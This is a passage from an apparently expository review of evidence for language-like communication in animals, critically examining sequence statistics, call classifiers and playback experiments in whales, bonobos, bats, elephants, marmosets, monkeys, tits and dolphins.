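Sequence statistics are more interesting for two animals than for one, because one might be responding to the other. *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs* (Maor Assayag, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that a whale's next coda is partly predictable from up to 10 of its partner's codas. The useful features were duration, the first two gaps between clicks, and the delay between one coda and the next. The researchers measured the dependence with mutual information and compared three kinds of predictive model, including a hidden Markov model (an older statistical method) and a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models). *WhaleLM* similarly found dependence on up to eight previous codas in an exchange.

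Roee Diamant, a co-author of the Assayag study, told the Israeli news site ynet that the study does not yet translate the codas. But he thinks it shows that whales exchange codas within a context that earlier codas have built up.

That is a natural reading, but as with the matching of durations, the two whales may simply be winding down together. What would count as influence is the extra help from the partner's codas once the whale's own are known:

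H(next coda | own past) − H(next coda | own past and partner's past).

Even this difference could be positive because of a shared circumstance, such as an approaching dive, so it needs suitable surrogates too.

Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, ran preregistered tests of this kind on the public data from Sharma and colleagues. Neighbouring codas overlapped in 25.4% of cases, compared with about 16% in surrogates that kept each whale's broad pattern of calling but disturbed the exact timing between whales. Turn-taking, where one whale starts within two seconds after another finishes, occurred in 13.6% of neighbouring pairs, compared with 23.4% in surrogates made by shuffling each whale's own gaps between codas. The whales tended either to call over each other or to leave a longer pause, both of which people mostly avoid in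 conversation.

The result depends on where the whales were. The recordings show when a coda reached the microphone, and sound takes about a second to travel 1.5 kilometres through water. Cordivari calculates that a constant delay of one second would remove both effects, so the findings rely on the assumption that the whales were within about 750 metres on average.

Rubato, the gradual drift in a whale's coda durations, survived every test, but the evidence that whales respond to it did not. Nearby codas from different whales varied in tempo together, with a correlation of 0.30, but surrogates with no link between the whales produced the same correlation. This weakens the earlier evidence that whales hear and match each other's durations, though it doesn't show that they can't. Cordivari did not test the models in the Assayag study, but those models also used duration, so they need the same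 control. The evidence on ornaments was also weaker than in the original study. Ornaments were associated with the edges of sequences only when the analysis used a gap of 10 to 15 seconds to separate sequences.

If one whale's codas do influence another's, that would fit Rendell's comparison of codas with a chorus at least as well as a comparison with conversation. People clapping in time also influence one another, and you could predict one person's next clap from a neighbour's last ten.

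### From order to composition in bonobos

To show a closer resemblance to language, researchers need evidence from outside the sequence. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) asked whether the meaning of a combination of calls depends on the meanings of its parts.

In the talk *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, Berthet (2025) describes two ways that meanings can combine. In trivial compositionality, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is blond and is a dancer. A "bad dancer" is an example of nontrivial compositionality, because "bad" changes what "dancer" contributes and the phrase doesn't mean a bad person who also dances. Earlier studies had suggested that animals lack nontrivial compositionality.

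The New York Times (2025) reports that Mélissa Berthet made 400 hours of recordings in the Kokolopori Bonobo Reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The analysis used about 700 calls and call combinations. For each one, the researchers filled in a checklist of more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing, what was going on nearby and what happened afterwards.

They then used a method from distributional semantics, the approach behind word embeddings, to place two calls close together if bonobos gave them in similar situations. They counted a combination as compositional if its two parts differed in meaning and its own meaning differed from each part's but was related to both. Four combinations met these criteria, and the researchers judged three of them nontrivial. In one of these, a bonobo gives a "peep", which they gloss as "I would like to", before a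 "whistle", glossed as "let's stay together". Bonobos use the pair in tense social situations.

Nontrivial compositionality is hard to distinguish from an idiom here. Suppose 10% of A calls, 10% of B calls and 70% of AB sequences occur in tense situations. Adding the two parts can't explain the 70%, so A may be modifying B. But AB could equally be a fixed signal for tension that happens to contain the sounds of A and B, much as "kick the bucket" contains "bucket". The third criterion is supposed to exclude idioms, but it relies on finding similarity to both parts among several hundred features that people chose. With so many features and so few examples of the rarer combinations, some similarity is easy to find.

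In Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, an outside sceptic raised the same worry, saying it would challenge his position if researchers did the same work with bacteria and didn't find the same thing. Simon Townsend replied that nontrivial compositionality may be more widespread than people have assumed, but he doubts that it is very extensive outside primates, let alone in bacteria. The sceptic has a point about method, because a test that every system passes is uninformative. Simulated bonobos would be a more practical control than bacteria. Researchers could simulate animals that give call A in one kind of situation, call B in another, and both when the situations coincide, then see how often the analysis reports nontrivial compositionality.

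The checklist includes what other bonobos did after a call, but observation alone can't separate the effect of the call from that of the situation. If the group calms down after a peep and a whistle, the calls may have calmed it or the quarrel may have been ending anyway. Townsend's group had separated the two effects in an earlier experiment with chimpanzees. According to the New York Times, chimpanzees that heard either an "alarm-huu" or a "waa-bark" alone glanced over for just a few seconds. Some that heard both together leaped into a tree, as apes typically do when a snake is nearby. Other researchers have used playback to test the order of calls in tits. Such experiments are slow, so the bonobo team looked for another method.

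The Jeremy Coller Foundation lists the bonobo study among the finalists for its 2026 prize, despite the rule about measured responses. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Townsend says the study suggests that our ancestors already used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago. That conclusion requires that the bonobo result hold for listeners as well as for the checklist, and that people and bonobos inherited the ability from a common ancestor instead of evolving it separately.

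### What each result can rule out

Each of these statistics rules out some simple explanation of how the signals arise. The table applies only to results that have already passed a check for small-sample effects.

| Result | Account it rules out | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to Zipf's law | The animal uses all its units equally often | Random typing, music |
| Better fit than shuffled sequences | The units come in random order | Learned sequences with no meaning |
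| Law of abbreviation | Length has nothing to do with frequency | Saving effort while copying |
| Menzerath's law | Elements keep the same length however long the sequence | Shortage of breath |
| Conditional entropy below entropy | Each signal is independent of the last | Repetition or habit |
| Prediction from a partner's signals, beyond the animal's own past and shared circumstances | The two animals call independently | Keeping time together |
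| A combination used in different situations from its parts | The combination is just its parts added together | An idiom, or a signal that listeners ignore |

Failing one of these tests rules out very little. A well-compressed text file uses its symbols almost equally often, with hardly any dependence between them, yet a program can recover every word of the original. Killer whales failed Youngblood's test of Menzerath's law, but nobody takes that as evidence that they communicate less than humpbacks. Some artificial agents have developed working codes that break the law of abbreviation by using longer messages for the most common things.

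## What does a classifier of caller, addressee or context show?

Statistics on the order of calls cannot show who is calling, to whom or why. To find out, researchers label each recorded call with the caller, the addressee (the animal the call is meant for) or the context, and train a classifier to predict the label from the sound. Reports that elephants call each other by name are based largely on a study of this kind.

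### What a score above chance proves

If a classifier beats chance on calls it did not train on, the recordings contain information about the label. This does not show that any animal uses that information, or that the caller is trying to convey it. People can often recognise a colleague by her cough, but she doesn't cough to identify herself.

The amount of information can also be small. Suppose a program chooses among K equally common labels and is right a share p of the time. Its guesses then carry at least

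I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p) / (K − 1)) bits.

A program that guesses at chance, where p = 1/K, gets 0 bits. With two options, a program that is always right gets 1 bit, and one that is right 75% of the time gets only 0.19. The recordings must contain at least as much information as the guesses, because the program had no other input. Some of that information may not come from the call, since a recording also contains other sounds.

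### How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Suppose a researcher has 100 monkey calls, 60 of them to Kit, 20 to Lou and 20 to Max. A program that ignores the sound and always answers "Kit" is right 60% of the time, while picking one of the three names at random would be right only 33% of the time. Balanced accuracy, also called unweighted average recall, removes this advantage by calculating accuracy separately for each addressee and then averaging the results. The program gets 100% for Kit and 0% for both Lou and Max, so it scores only 33%.

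Suppose Ana made all the calls to Kit, Bea all those to Lou and Cleo all those to Max. A program that recognises the three voices will name the right addressee every time, even if each monkey calls to everyone in the same way. Researchers can prevent this by training and testing on one caller at a time.

Recording sessions cause a similar problem. Ana might make all the calls, but be with Kit beside a stream on Monday and with Lou in a dry wood on Tuesday. If the researcher splits the calls at random, both the training and test sets include calls from Monday, so the program can tell Kit from Lou by the sound of the stream alone. This is why a classifier of zebra finch callers scored 0.81 when the training and test calls shared sessions, but 0.44 when they didn't. Testing on days left out of training solves the problem, but requires at least two days with each addressee.

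A program that passes all these tests may still have learned to detect Ana's mood. If Kit is Ana's rival and Lou is her sister, Ana may call louder and faster to Kit every day. Her calls then carry real information that any listener could use, but the information is about how agitated she is, and a call to another rival might sound the same.

Many studies use a permutation test, in which researchers shuffle the labels or the acoustic measurements many times and check that the classifier does better on the real data. This accounts for Kit's 60 calls, but it cannot reveal whether the classifier relies on the voices, the stream or the mood. Shuffling also breaks the link between these and the addressee, so a classifier that relies on the stream will still do much better on the real data than on the shuffled data.

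### What fruit bats quarrel about

*Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior* (Prat, Taub and Yovel, 2016) applied classifiers to the calls Egyptian fruit bats make when they squabble. The team filmed and recorded 22 captive bats around the clock for 75 days. Trained students watched the videos and noted who had called, to whom, in what situation and what happened next. The team discarded nearly 90% of the 162,376 vocalisations, mainly because it was unclear which bat had called, and analysed 14,863 from seven adult females.

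Nearly all of these bats' roost calls come from quarrels between two animals, and the calls sound much alike to people. The program built a statistical profile of the sound spectrum for each label and assigned each new call to the label whose profile matched it best. The last column below shows the formula above applied to the results.

| What the program predicted | Options | Balanced accuracy | Chance | Information, at least |
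|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | 7 | 71% | 14% | 1.19 bits |
| Context (food, mating, perch or sleeping place) | 4 | 61% | 25% | 0.42 bits |
| Addressee, for the caller with most data | 3 | 50% | 33% | 0.08 bits |
| Whether the two bats then parted | 2 | 62% | 50% | 0.04 bits |

The calls therefore contain a good deal of information about the caller but very little that this method could detect about the addressee. Part of the information about the addressee was only its sex, which the program identified correctly 64% of the time. Prat and colleagues compared this to a person using the same words with a different intonation for men and women, and did not claim that bats have names.

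The researchers ruled out several easy explanations. They tested addressees separately for each caller, so the program could not infer the addressee by recognizing the caller's voice. The program could still predict context when they left out bats with food in their mouths, but it could not do so from stretches of recording without a call.

Their test separated training and test calls less strictly by time. The program trained on every call but one, then predicted that one, so its training data could include calls from the same evening or even the same quarrel. A bat that was hoarse that evening or unusually close to the microphone would then be easier to classify. The check on silent stretches can detect background noise but not changes in the voice. However, the program did not use the rhythm of the calls, so a bat may be able to extract more information from them than the program did.

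Agitation could explain much of the result for context. *Social Vocalizations of Big Brown Bats Vary with Behavioral Context* reports that, in another species, the calls changed with the level of aggression, as did the size and duration of the rise in heart rate. If fruit bats get angrier over food than over a sleeping place, a classifier can separate the two contexts even if no call refers to food. Prat and colleagues accept that the differences might come from emotion, and point out that an eavesdropping bat could still learn something from them. It could, but the calls would then be more like an angry tone of voice than like words about food.

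The study did not play calls back to the bats, so it could not show whether they use any of this. Eight years later, researchers studying elephants wrote that it was still unknown whether the bats perceive the information about the addressee.

### Do elephants have names?

The elephant expert Joyce Poole noticed that when an African savanna elephant rumbled, sometimes the whole group answered and sometimes only one elephant did (Neme, 2024, *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature*). She suspected that elephants could direct a call to an individual, but did not know how to test this.

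Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, looked for such calls in 469 rumbles recorded in Amboseli and Samburu, Kenya, between 1986 and 2022. The rumbles came from 101 callers and went to 117 receivers. They included contact calls to relatives at a distance, greetings, and calls from females caring for a calf. The researchers identified the receiver of a contact call as the only adult family member more than about 50 metres away, or the only elephant that answered or approached. They left out calls with an uncertain receiver.

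The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree predicts the receiver from a series of tests on the acoustic measurements, and the forest outputs the most common prediction. For the 437 calls with a known caller, the classifier identified the right receiver 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% when the measurements were shuffled. The shuffled score is a fairer comparison than an even guess among 117 elephants, which would be right less than 1% of the time. One elephant had received 40 of the 469 calls, so always choosing that elephant would be right about 8.5% of the time.

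At least half of the receivers had only one caller in the data, so the program could have done well by recognising callers. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared pairs of calls from the same elephant. Calls to the same receiver were more similar than calls to different receivers who had the same type of relationship with the caller, such as mother and young calf. The difference remained after they controlled for context and for whether the calls came from the same day.

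This comparison is better evidence than the 27.5%. Calls from the same day resembled each other, and the split into training and test data ignored dates, so some of the program's success may have come from matching calls made on the same day. But the effect in the comparison was modest, since having the same receiver explained only about 6% of the variation in similarity that the other factors left unexplained.

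Among calls on which the program's answer hardly changed from run to run, it got 42% of contact calls right, 47% of caregiving calls and only 4% of greetings. A name would be most useful when the other elephant is out of sight, which fits the figure for contact calls. The caregiving figure is harder to interpret, because a calf may hear most of these calls from its own mother, and the program could then identify the calf from her voice alone.

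#### One name or many?

If an elephant has a name in the ordinary sense, different callers should use the same one. The researchers tested this by training the program on some elephants' calls to a receiver and testing it on other elephants' calls to the same receiver. It was right 1.1% of the time, slightly less often than with shuffled measurements (1.4%). Calls from different elephants to the same receiver were a little more alike than calls to different receivers, but this accounted for only about 0.4% of the remaining variation. The researchers also did not adjust that analysis for calls recorded on the same day.

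Pardo and colleagues describe the evidence for shared names as mixed, which overstates it. They suggest that the sample may have been too small, or that callers use overlapping labels. Pardo's example in Neme is a woman whom different people call Liz, Elizabeth and Ellie.

They also asked whether callers imitate the elephant they are addressing, as dolphins do when they copy another's signature whistle. In about 60% of the calls they could test, the caller sounded less like the receiver than it usually did. The program beat its shuffled versions both on these calls and on the ones that sounded more like the receiver. Imitation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the researchers say a firm conclusion would need far more recordings of each caller.

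#### What the elephants did

The playback experiment tested whether the differences matter to elephants. The team played rumbles to 17 elephants in Samburu from a hidden loudspeaker about 50 metres away. Most of them heard two calls from the same caller, at least a week apart. The test call had originally been addressed to the elephant hearing it, and the control had been addressed to another elephant. The team varied the order. Most recordings served as the test call for one elephant and the control for another, so the result could not come from some recordings being more exciting in general. The observers did not know which kind of call they were playing or scoring.

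The elephants approached and answered sooner, and called about 2.4 times as often, when the call had been meant for them. When a matriarch named Donatella heard a recording of Frida calling her, she called eight times, approached the loudspeaker and searched behind it. She called once and stayed where she was when the recording was of Frida calling a cousin.

The elephants were not significantly more watchful after one kind of call than the other. Pardo and colleagues tested five kinds of response and did not correct for the number of tests. A strict correction would lower the threshold for significance from P = 0.05 to 0.01. The results for time to approach (P = 0.009) and time to answer (P = 0.005) would still be significant. The result for number of calls is borderline, because a proof copy of the paper gives P = 0.009 in the text and 0.013 in a table.

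#### The objections

Yossi Yovel, who co-wrote the bat study, told Neme that fewer than 500 calls is a very small number for such a study. He added that a sound counts as a name only if several callers use it. He said that if a person always greeted one friend with a repeated "hi" and another with a repeated "hey", the program would probably label "hi" and "hey" as the friends' names.

The playback experiment doesn't resolve his objection. Donatella may know how Frida greets her, just as a person can tell from a partner's "hello" on the phone that the call isn't for work. Frida would then be addressing Donatella individually, which would be a remarkable finding about elephants, but the sound wouldn't have to be a label for Donatella.

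Kurt Hammerschmidt, a specialist in vocal communication at the German Primate Center, went further and told the Science Media Centre in Spain that he found no evidence of name-like calls. He argued that names form clearly distinct categories, like "Joe" and "Mary", and that the study had found no such categories. His criticism is fair, because the researchers could not see a label in the spectrograms or isolate one. They think a label makes up only a small part of each rumble.

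His argument about accuracy is weaker. He said a good result should be at least four to ten times the random level. In his example, a program matched monkey "coo" calls to the right one of 67 females 68.5% of the time, about 46 times the rate of an even guess. The elephant result is 32 times the rate of an even guess and 3.4 times the stricter, shuffled level. This ratio depends mostly on the number of options, since even a perfect classifier with two options scores only twice the chance level.

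Hammerschmidt also thought the calls showed imperfect imitation, but that is hard to reconcile with the 60% of calls that were less like the receiver's own calls than usual. In the playback test, by his count, only three of the 17 elephants called more in response to the test call, and he could not see how the reported result was significant. A few very vocal animals, such as Donatella, can strongly affect a test of total call counts. The elephants' quicker approaches are a separate measure, but that result also needs repeating because only 17 animals were tested.

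### Marmosets behind a screen

Marmosets, which are small monkeys, are easier to record than elephants. In *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*, Oren, Shapira and colleagues (2024) put two marmosets in a room, let them see each other, and then placed a screen between them. The monkeys exchanged "phee" calls, which marmosets use to keep in touch. The team tested various pairings of ten monkeys from three families and collected 53,993 calls, more than 100 times as many as in the elephant study.

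The team trained a separate random forest for each caller, so the caller's voice could not reveal the addressee, and used 100 calls per addressee in each training set, so no addressee had an advantage. The average area under the curve was 0.80. This is the probability that a classifier scores a call made to a given animal higher for that animal than a call made to another, and guessing would give 0.5. When the team tested the classifiers on whole sessions left out of training, accuracy did not differ significantly. This guards against the stream problem much better than the tests of the bat and elephant classifiers did.

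Oren and colleagues treated every call as meant for the monkey behind the screen, although some might have been meant for someone else. Accuracy fell during roughly the first 20 calls of a session and then rose. They suggest that the caller was at first unsure who was there, or gradually settled on the right label. The caller's mood could equally explain the rise, if it took time to settle. If a marmoset is always tense near one partner and relaxed near another, its calls will differ in the same way in every session, so testing the classifier on sessions left out of training won't reveal that it is detecting mood.

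#### Do families share labels?

A program trained on all ten monkeys together could also identify the addressee better than chance, though less well than the programs trained on single callers. Calls to the same addressee were more alike when the callers belonged to the same family. Within a family, calls to the same addressee were more alike than calls to different addressees. If this holds up, several marmosets use the same label for an individual, which the elephants did not seem to do.

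Two calls counted as similar if the trees in the random forest often sorted them into the same final group. But the forest had been trained to sort calls by addressee, so it could have grouped two calls to the same addressee simply because it had memorised them. The comparison is convincing only for calls that the trees were not trained on. Calls to the same addressee might also be similar without containing a label, because two members of a family might react to the same neighbour with the same alarm or indifference.

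Oren and colleagues argue that the labels are learned. In two of the families, the adults were unrelated and had met as adults, so inheritance is unlikely to explain their similar calls. They add that no monkey is born knowing the labels of its future companions, but this is evidence of learning only if the calls are labels.

#### The marmosets' replies

In the playback experiment, a computer replaced one monkey in a dialogue and answered with recorded calls. All three marmosets tested were more likely to answer calls that had originally been addressed to them. The team then ran each monkey's replies through its own classifier to see whom they were addressing. For two of the monkeys, Baloo and Adonis, the classifier picked the monkey whose call had been played more often than chance. For Bolt, it did no better than chance on average. Bolt tended to answer two other monkeys with calls that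 the classifier labeled as addressed to Bhumi, the alpha female.

The replies from Baloo and Adonis link hearing a particular caller to producing the sound that goes with that animal. But a marmoset that recognised Bhumi's voice and became tense would also produce its usual call to Bhumi. Three animals are too few to show how common either pattern is.

#### The dispute over the word "name"

Kelly Jaakkola, research director at the Dolphin Research Center in Florida, published a critique in 2025. Zoo Logic's *A Marmoset By Any Other Name* (2025), a podcast episode about it, reports that she considered the computing method sound and promising, but thought another explanation fitted the data better than names of the kind people and dolphins use.

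In *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*, a reply with the same title as the original paper, Oren and Omer (2025) defend the claim that the labels are learned, arbitrary and stable, and argue that vocal accommodation cannot explain the results. Accommodation is the tendency of animals, including people, to sound more like those they spend time with. *Dynamic vocal learning in adult marmoset monkeys* tracked marmosets for up to 85 days after they met a new partner and found that both partners' calls changed to become more alike, quickly at first and then more slowly.

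General accommodation would make a family sound alike whoever they were calling. It would not by itself make their calls to Bhumi more alike than their calls to Bolt, so the reply is persuasive on this point. It is less persuasive about mood, because a stable feeling about an individual would also produce the stable link between call and individual that Oren and Omer take as a sign of an internal representation of identity.

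No independent group appears to have tested the marmoset labels since. GmSLM scored real replies higher than replies to a different marmoset, which supports the claim that marmoset calls carry information about the addressee but doesn't help settle whether the calls contain names.

### Which whale is clicking, and what is it doing?

Research on sperm whales shows how much a recording session can contribute to a classifier's score. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* describes a model with two separate encoders, networks that turn their input into an embedding. One takes the gaps between clicks, the other takes a spectrogram of the coda, and a third network combines their outputs. The model uses two encoders because rhythm and the sound of the clicks may carry different information about a whale, as words and voice do for a person.

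The researchers tested it on 1,383 codas from three families off Dominica, of which 754 came from 11 whales they could identify. They compared it with simpler methods and with large pretrained models, first on codas split at random between training and testing, then on codas from dates left out of training. The scores for naming the caller are macro-F1, which is the average of the whales' individual scores. Missed codas and false attributions both lower a whale's score, and a perfect score is 1.

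| What the classifier used | Random split | New dates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between clicks | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Coarse spectrum over time | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Both of these, simply joined | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| The dual-channel model | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| AVES, trained on animal sounds | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The simple combination beat the new model on the random split. On new dates, no method beat the timing of the clicks alone, and the methods that depended on the spectrum lost most of their success. The most likely reason is that they had learned the recording equipment, the distance to the whale or the noise of the sea that day. The size of the drop is uncertain because each test on new dates had only three rounds and covered only three to six of the whales at a time.

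Naming the family was easier, but a model could do it partly by recognising when a coda was recorded. Of the 368 codas from 2005, 358 came from a single family, so a model that recognises something peculiar to the 2005 recordings can name the family for almost all of them. The dual-channel model's score for families fell from 0.90 to 0.60 on dates it had not been trained on. When the researchers left whole years out of training, the score ranged from 0.35 to 0.77 depending on the year. This casts doubt on the high scores for families that pretrained models such as BirdNET had achieved on sperm whale codas.

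An accuracy figure also means little without the number of animals the program had to choose from. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* cites earlier work that identified the caller from the timing of 5R1 codas, which have five evenly spaced clicks. Accuracy was 73% to 83% within a family, but only 46% when whales from different families were pooled.

Predicting behaviour raises the same problems. WhaleLM could predict from a sequence of codas what the whales were doing and what they would do next. Since sperm whales socialise between long dives, some of a model's accuracy might come from inferring how long the whales had been at the surface. It would be useful to compare WhaleLM with a model given only the time since the last dive, the number of whales present and their recent behaviour. If WhaleLM were more accurate, the codas would be adding information, though that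 information could still be a by-product of excitement or tiredness.

The change in the whales' codas around the birth of Rounder's calf in 2023 is even harder to interpret because the codas, however many were recorded, all came from one birth. The change might be related to the newborn, the excitement, or an unusual gathering of whales that would have sounded the same without a calf. Telling these explanations apart requires recordings of other births, and of occasions without a birth when the family was just as excited or the same whales were together.

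### From a correlation to a name

Yovel's requirement that several callers use a name is slightly too strict as a definition, since a pet name that only one person uses is still a name, but it makes sense as a standard of evidence. If only Frida makes a certain sound to Donatella, it is very hard to tell whether the sound is a label, a habit or an expression of feeling. If a program trained on Frida and her sister can pick out a third elephant's calls to Donatella, recorded on other days, then something in the sound is specific to Donatella rather than to one caller's relationship with her.

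The third elephant might still share Frida's feelings about Donatella, so researchers need to distinguish a label from a tone that reflects the relationship. The best way to do this is to compare recordings from before and after a relationship changes. When a young marmoset grows up and becomes a rival, or an elephant takes over as matriarch, the others' tone towards it should change, but their label for it should stay the same. Researchers could run this test without knowing which part of the call is the label.

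A name also has to be arbitrary, meaning that nothing about the animal determines the sound. Dolphins' labels are only partly arbitrary, since they copy a whistle that the other dolphin already uses for itself. The National Wildlife Federation's *Humans Are Not the Only Animals That Use Names* reports experiments suggesting that dolphins do connect the whistle with its owner. For elephants and marmosets, ruling out imitation isn't enough to show that a label is arbitrary, because the call could still describe the animal, as a special deep rumble for large elephants would.

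To show that animals learn labels, researchers would have to record them while they are learning. A captive marmoset colony suits this because people decide who joins and when. Researchers could record the residents before a stranger arrives and for several months afterwards. If the residents are learning a label for the newcomer, their calls to it should become more alike, and should do so faster than their calls to other marmosets. A second newcomer of the same sex, age and rank should end up with a different label.

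Finally, the animal has to respond to the label itself. In the elephant and marmoset playbacks, each animal heard whole calls from callers who had addressed it before, so it could have recognised a familiar way of calling instead. A harder test would add the supposed label to a neutral call from a caller who had never addressed the animal. Nobody can make that recording for elephants yet, because nobody knows which part of a rumble would be the name.

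## What do playback experiments establish?

Playback experiments can show that a call causes a response, which a classifier cannot do. Donatella the elephant provided this kind of evidence when she walked up to a loudspeaker playing Frida's call. Leopard alarms and leopards usually occur together, so a monkey that runs up a tree may have heard the call, seen the leopard or followed its neighbours. A researcher with a hidden loudspeaker can play the call at a quiet moment when no leopard is about. If monkeys run when they hear the call, but stay put when they hear a control sound in the same situation, the call made them run.

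Suppose monkeys run after 90% of natural leopard alarms, 60% of recorded ones and 5% of control sounds. The recorded call raises the chance of running by 55 percentage points compared with control sounds. Natural alarms raise it by another 30 points, which may come from the sight of the leopard, the caller's behaviour, or whatever the loudspeaker failed to reproduce.

### Designing a fair test

The control should differ from the test call only in the feature under study. In *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, Suzuki, Wheatcroft and Griesser (2016) played Japanese tits complete calls and shorter versions made by deleting the first or second part, so all the versions a bird heard came from the same caller. The control was background noise from the same recordings, taken from moments when no bird was calling.

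A researcher also needs several recordings of each type of call. Suppose 30 monkeys hear one recorded alarm and one recorded contact call, and 25 of them flee only from the alarm. This is strong evidence that monkeys respond differently to those two recordings, but the reason might be that the alarm is louder, comes from a feared male or has a snapping twig in the background. Testing more monkeys doesn't rule out these explanations, because the sample still contains only one alarm. Treating such a test as if it had 30 independent alarms is called pseudoreplication. Suzuki and colleagues avoided it by making 21 sets of sounds from the calls of 17 birds and using a different set for each of 21 listeners.

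Scorers should not know which sound was playing, because they can easily judge that an animal "looked alert" when they expect it to. The elephant observers did not know which sound was playing. Scorers can watch drone video with the sound off.

When a call gets no obvious response, researchers can use habituation. They play examples of call type A from different callers until the animal stops reacting, then play another A and then a B, each from a new caller. If the animal ignores the new A but reacts to the B, it treats the difference between call types as more important than the difference between callers. Without the extra A, a reaction to the B might only mean that the animal had noticed a new voice.

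### Do vervet alarms refer to predators?

The vervet experiments of 1980 impressed people partly because listeners responded differently to each of the three alarm calls. If the calls had differed only in how frightened the caller sounded, listeners should have responded the same way to all three, varying only in intensity.

Biologists came to call alarms like these "functionally referential". The usual definition, given in *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, requires callers to give the call reliably to one kind of thing and listeners to respond as they would if they perceived that thing themselves. Researchers have since reported such calls in many species. *Systems Underlying Human and Old World Monkey Communication* describes tamarins with separate alarms for threats from the air and on the ground, and meerkat alarms carry information about both the type of predator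 and the urgency.

Playback tests only the second part of the definition, and the first part is now in doubt for vervets. Price and colleagues found that vervets also give calls similar to their alarm calls during fights. *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* concludes more generally that the tight links between one call and one predator "have mostly dissolved". *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys*, a 2025 study, still overlooks the distinction between the two parts. It reports that males who heard their species' alarm calls took suitable action against predators, and its summary equates this with functional reference.

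If one call occurs in several situations, listeners need other information to interpret it. Price and Fischer (2013), in *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey*, found that both the type of call and the context affected what these close relatives of vervets inferred from it. This weakens the reading of the original vervet result as evidence that each call has a fixed meaning. A vervet that hears a "rraup" from a loudspeaker on a quiet morning may look up because an eagle is the most likely explanation in that context. During a fight with a neighbouring group, it might interpret the same call differently.

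The older dispute is whether the call makes a monkey think of an eagle or just makes it look up. The 1980 responses fit both accounts. One way to distinguish them is to play a monkey an eagle alarm and, a few minutes later, the shriek of an eagle. If the alarm led the monkey to expect an eagle, the shriek should cause little new alarm, but if the alarm only made it look up, the shriek should surprise it. Even a weak response to the shriek wouldn't show that the caller meant to tell anyone about an eagle.

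Recent work on apes has tried to test for mental representations directly. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* reports that alarm calls evoked representations of both an emotion and an object in a bonobo, while food calls did not. The study tested only one animal, so it shows at most that alarm calls can evoke such representations in bonobos.

### The order of calls in Japanese tits

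Japanese tits give "ABC" calls to warn of predators and "D" calls to attract other birds, such as a mate when a parent is at the nest. When the tits gather to harass a predator, they often give both calls together, as ABC–D. Suzuki and colleagues wanted to know whether listeners combine the meanings of the two calls.

In the first experiment, each of 21 birds heard ABC, D, ABC–D and background noise. ABC made them turn their heads from side to side, as if scanning for danger. D made them more likely to come within two metres of the loudspeaker, and ABC–D had both effects. Across the trials, birds that scanned more were no more or less likely to approach, which suggests that the two responses are separate and that one part of the call does not merely strengthen the response to the other.

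The birds could still have been reacting to two separate calls played close together, so a second experiment compared ABC–D with the reverse order, D–ABC. The birds scanned less and seldom approached when they heard the reversed call, even though it contained the same notes. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that tits hear ABC–D as a single compound with a rule about its order, and called this compositional syntax.

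*Meaningful syntactic structure in songbird vocalizations?* objects that D–ABC is not a natural call. Animals often respond weakly to sounds outside their repertoire, so the result can be explained without a rule of syntax. A tit could also have learned ABC–D as a single fixed signal for mobbing.

Suzuki's group answered both points by replacing the D with "tää", the equivalent call of the willow tit, a related species that lives in the same woods. The tits responded to ABC–tää much as they did to their own ABC–D. They could hardly have learned this mixture as a whole, and it is just as artificial as D–ABC, so artificiality alone does not stop them from responding to a call.

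This answer depends on tits having learned what tää means, and *Compositionality in human and animal communication* questions that. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a related species that they never meet, so they evidently don't always need experience to understand another species. If tää simply sounds enough like D, then ABC–tää is just an unusual version of a familiar call. A stricter test would use a foreign call that sounds nothing like D and that captive tits had learned to associate with the company of other birds.

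The combination also has simpler explanations. The linguist Philippe Schlenker has suggested that ABC–D might be two separate utterances, a warning followed by a summons. *Call combinations in birds and the evolution of compositional syntax*, by Suzuki's group, replies that tits keep scanning as they approach, rather than scanning first and approaching afterwards. That weakens the idea that the birds carry out two orders in sequence, but they could still be hearing both orders and acting on them together. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* prefers this additive reading, "scan and approach", because it assumes less. In Berthet's terms for bonobos, this would be trivial compositionality, like "blond dancer".

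A later experiment used two loudspeakers ten metres apart. Tits mobbed when the warning and the summons came in the natural order from one loudspeaker, but not when each came from a different one. The experimenters saw this as evidence for a simple form of Merge, the operation that in some theories of grammar joins two words into a unit. *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* offers the simpler explanation that calls from two places sound like two birds giving different calls, rather than one bird giving a mobbing call.

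The playbacks showed, as recordings could not have, that tits respond one way to ABC and another way to D, that they give both responses to the combination, and that their response depends on the order. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a rule that covers a single combination should be called syntax.

### Signature whistles

Dolphin research shows what playback can do when a team knows its animals individually. In the 1960s, Melba and David Caldwell recorded captive dolphins in isolation and found that each mostly made one whistle of its own, now called its signature whistle. Sayigh (2026) writes in *How dolphins communicate* that when her team briefly catches wild dolphins in Sarasota Bay for health checks, about 85% of each animal's whistles are its signature whistle. The database of these recordings now holds nearly 1,000 sessions with 324 dolphins. Free-swimming dolphins make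 the same whistles, so signature whistles are not just a reaction to being caught.

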